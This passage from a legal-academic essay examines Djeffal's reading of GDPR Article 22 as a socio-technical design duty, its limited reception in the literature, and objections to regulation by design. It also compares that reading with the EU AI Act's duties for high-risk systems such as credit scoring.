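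Both versions would keep the safeguards clause. Judging by the mark-up in a draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in June, the Commission proposed new text only for paragraphs 1 and 2, so paragraph 3 and its "suitable measures" would stay. The June draft rewrites the whole article but repeats the clause almost word for word in a new paragraph 2, including "at least" and the controller's duty to "implement" the measures. Both versions also keep the clause for decisions that a law authorises. Djeffal's argument from the text would therefore be no stronger or weaker than it is now.

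The clause might even matter more. If banks can rely on the contract exception more easily, they will take more decisions to which the clause applies, and the question whether a human should decide will arise mainly under "suitable measures". The Commission's proposal also gives advice on choosing a design, though only in a recital, which the Council of the EU reproduced in its February draft. Under that recital, a controller with several equally effective automated solutions "should use the less intrusive one".

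A less noticed amendment in the June draft could do more for design than any of this. It extends Article 25, the GDPR's express design rule, to processors, the firms that handle personal data on a controller's behalf. A company that runs scoring software for banks on its own servers would then have its own design duty, while the safeguards clause in Article 22 would still bind only the banks.

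## How the reading was received and what Djeffal made of it later

Djeffal's reading of Article 22 has drawn little response. Scopus, a large database of academic literature, lists eight citations of his 2020 article, though the true number is probably somewhat higher because Scopus covers German legal commentaries and handbooks poorly. The count also doesn't separate authors who accept the design duty from those who only draw on the article's history of the rule. Still, several later works on the same questions do not cite the article.

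In 2022, Thouvenin and colleagues surveyed the dispute over whether Article 22 is a ban or a right, and listed 17 works in a footnote on the majority view. One of these works takes no side. The footnote does not include Djeffal, who had set out the same dispute two years earlier and also takes no side. In *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024), Palmiotto studied automated systems in European migration and asylum offices. The scholars she reviews on Article 22 mostly criticize the rule as too narrow, too unclear or too weak. She does not mention the opposite view, that lawyers have underrated it.

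Among the works that don't cite Djeffal, Loredan's dissertation comes closest to his subject. She writes that an extensive literature review found no earlier study of the right to an explanation from the perspective of Article 25. That may be strictly true, since Djeffal discussed explanations under Article 22. But he had linked Articles 22 and 25 five years before her dissertation, and her bibliography lists none of his work.

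Public dispute sharpened the arguments about a right to an explanation. Djeffal's reading has had no such dispute, so its weak points have had less scrutiny than they deserve. This neglect does not count against his argument.

### From Article 22 to a general theory

On 2 June 2021 Djeffal presented his reading to an online seminar at the University of Oxford as a "reinterpretation" of Article 22, according to the Technical University of Munich's *List of Events* (2022). A month later his article *Art. 22 DSGVO als sozio-technische Gestaltungsnorm* appeared in a German data protection journal. Lawyers normally interpret a rule and then decide whether the facts of a case fall under it. The article adds the task of influencing how an organisation designs its system.

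It also argues that current legislation makes this reading desirable on policy grounds. Djeffal presumably had in mind the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the Commission had proposed that April. But the proposal could also count against this reading. If lawmakers thought they needed a new act with express design duties, they may not have believed that Article 22 already imposed such duties.

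After that, his interest moved away from Article 22. By June 2022 he was lecturing on law by design in robots for elderly care. He used the title *Law by Design Obligations* for an abstract (Djeffal, 2024) and again for a full article in November 2025. The Technical University of Munich lists one Scopus citation for the article so far.

The 2025 article defines a law-by-design obligation as one that concerns the creation and development of a technology throughout its lifecycle, aims to build legal goals into that process, and leaves some discretion over the means. Djeffal traces such duties to the data protection law of the 1970s. At first they served data protection and security, but he now finds 45 design goals in EU legislation. The exact number depends on how one divides the goals, since a duty to make a system accurate, robust and secure could count as one goal or three, but the growth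 is hard to dispute. The abstract presents this growth as a trend across European technology law and does not mention Article 22.

Article 22 fits this definition only in part. It clearly has a legal goal and leaves the controller discretion over the means, but unlike Article 25, it makes no express link to development. The argument from effectiveness can supply that link, but the definition presupposes what the 2020 article had to prove.

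Djeffal's later work also says that lawmakers writing a design duty like this one must decide whom it covers and how detailed its goals are. They can also prescribe repeated assessments, ways for organisations to learn from one another, and means of holding those organisations to account. Article 22 settles hardly anything beyond its own scope and goal. Most of the rest has to come from other parts of the GDPR, such as the impact assessment in Article 35, the rules on data protection officers and the fines. Article 35 gives the design duty a starting point that Article 22 lacks, because the controller must finish the assessment before the processing begins.

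### Objections to regulation by design

Legal scholars have criticised regulation by design. Their objections would apply to Article 22 if Djeffal's reading is right, though they were not directed at him.

One objection is that designers end up making rules, because laws use general terms and someone has to decide what those terms mean before they can be programmed. The hypothetical housing benefit software, for instance, rejects an application if the income figures differ by more than a set amount. If the law doesn't specify that amount and someone on the software project picks 10%, the figure then works like a rule, although no elected body has voted on it. It may stay in the code for a decade after the people who chose it have left.

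The open-ended duty Djeffal describes would not prevent this. But someone has to pick the figure with or without a design duty, and a duty could at least require the city to record why it chose 10% and to review the figure when working patterns change. Critics of the technique accept that lawmakers can use design rules in this way, to keep old choices from becoming fixed.

By-design duties also raise a constitutional worry. They are a form of co-regulation, in which the legislature sets a goal and businesses work out the details. This is harmless for details such as the format of a log file, but harder to accept when the details determine how far someone's fundamental rights reach, because Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on those rights to have a basis in law. Djeffal's 2020 version is open to this objection because it lets the controller weigh one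 person's rights against other aims. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is safer on this point because an authority or court makes the final decision on trade secrets.

In practice, a breach is hard to prove. Suppose a data protection authority wants to penalise the city because its software wrongly rejects seasonal workers. The city replies that it considered them but decided that fast payment for everyone else mattered more. The authority must then show that this choice went beyond the city's discretion, which is much harder than showing that the city never appointed an official to review rejections. In 2017, *Data Protection by Design and by Default* made a similar complaint about Article 25, arguing that the provision is unclear about methods, is not addressed directly to engineers and gives companies too little incentive to act.

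Authorities nevertheless apply Article 25. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023), a think tank, reported on its enforcement and cited the view that it helps close the gap between "law in books" and "law in practice". Dewitte (2024), in *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments*, analysed national authorities' decisions on data protection by design. So an open-ended design duty can be enforced. But Article 25 is easier to enforce than Article 22, because an authority can measure a system against a fixed set of data protection principles.

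In later work, Djeffal partly replies to this by treating documentation, specialised roles and enforcement mechanisms as parts of a well-made design duty. If the city has to record whom it expected the software to reject, the authority can read that record, and a missing entry is itself a breach. The risk is that organisations become good at writing assessments without changing the software.

The reply on shared learning seems more promising. Djeffal wants design duties to turn the separate efforts of organisations into collective knowledge. Once other cities know that one city's software rejects seasonal workers, they can hardly claim that a system with the same flaw has suitable safeguards. The duty then becomes more definite with experience. It also comes to resemble the lists of safeguards that Djeffal criticised in 2020, although a list based on known failures is easier to defend than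 one drawn up in advance. None of this answers the constitutional worry, because a software firm still makes the choices, however well documented they are.

### From the White Paper to the AI Act

In 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on how it might regulate AI. It set out possible requirements for training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for uses such as remote biometric identification. Djeffal commented that all of these were already within the scope of Article 22, since it "does not really exclude any measure" that helps to protect people. This is true, but it shows only that Article 22 permits these measures. A bank may choose representative training data as one of its suitable measures, but it is much harder to show that Article 22 obliges it to do so.

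Djeffal considered the White Paper's attention to governance, compliance and enforcement new. He thought it would add an "objective dimension" to Article 22, so that protection would no longer depend on individuals objecting and asserting their rights. The *SCHUFA* ruling later added part of that dimension by interpreting Article 22 as a ban that applies even if no one complains.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turned the White Paper's general requirements into binding duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI that assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits.

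| White Paper (2020) | AI Act | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Article 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data and check them for bias |
| Data and record-keeping | Articles 11 and 12 | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs |
| Information | Article 13 | Make the system understandable to the organisations that use it and supply instructions |
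| Human oversight | Article 14 | Design the system so that people can monitor it and override its output |
| Robustness and accuracy | Article 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

Article 9 of the AI Act is closest to what Djeffal had read into Article 22, and it has no counterpart in the White Paper's list. Article 9 requires a risk management process that covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider must remove or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible.

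Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. The AI Act therefore applies to software vendors, whom Article 22 usually does not cover. COHUBICOL, a research project led by Hildebrandt, cited the draft Act's rules on oversight, accuracy and logs as examples of legal protection by design. The deployer, the organisation that uses a system, has lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effect of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them. This partly provides the deeper inquiry that Djeffal wanted in addition to the GDPR's impact assessment.

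Two of his remarks on the White Paper are now out of date. He noted with approval that the Commission proclaimed no new rights and resisted founding "a shiny new organisation". The Act as adopted contains a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, even if a human makes the decision. The Commission has also set up an AI Office, though within its own administration. Djeffal has since turned to enforcement, and the Technical University of Munich lists his 2025 commentary on Articles 74 to 84 of the Act, which deal mainly with market surveillance.

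### What is left for Article 22

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, someone refused a loan by an AI system has to rely mainly on the GDPR for protection against bad design.

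Even after 2027, the two laws will overlap only in part. Cooper (2025), in *EU AI Act and GDPR*, points out that automated processing ranges from simple rule-based algorithms to systems that learn and adapt, and is not always AI. The AI Act does not cover software that merely carries out rules written entirely by people, such as the housing benefit software, which only compares figures. That software can reject thousands of people without triggering any of the Act's design duties, but its rejections are still decisions under Article 22. Djeffal's reading could make the most practical difference for software of this kind.

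The AI Act also does less for the people affected. Human oversight under Article 14 lets staff monitor the system and intervene, but it does not entitle a rejected applicant to have someone reconsider her case, whereas Article 22 does. Palmiotto argues that design requirements must be coupled with rights, remedies and transparency for the individual after a decision is made. On that view, Article 22 is most useful for its three minimum rights, which Djeffal treats as only the start of the controller's obligations. Design requirements and individual rights support each other, however, because a bank can hardly reconsider a refusal properly unless its software was designed to keep the reasons.

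Some systems may fall outside both Article 22 and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Djeffal's example, software that picks out tax returns for review, probably takes no decision under Article 22, and under a recital of the AI Act, AI used in the administrative proceedings of tax authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. Such systems can still do harm. Palmiotto describes a British tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, which determined how closely officials examined them. The Home Office defended it as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", but withdrew it in August 2020 before a court could hear the case.

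Palmiotto shows that the EU Court has used the Charter itself to set design requirements for systems that flag people as suspicious. In cases on security and border checks, the Court relied on the rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination to require reliable, specific and up-to-date models and criteria. In a 2022 ruling on air passenger data, it also rejected self-learning systems that can change without human intervention, because neither a human reviewer nor the passenger could be sure how they worked. These rulings support Djeffal's general idea that people's rights can determine how an organisation builds its software. However, they do not rely on Article 22 and they concern state surveillance, so they are of little direct help to someone turned down by a private bank.
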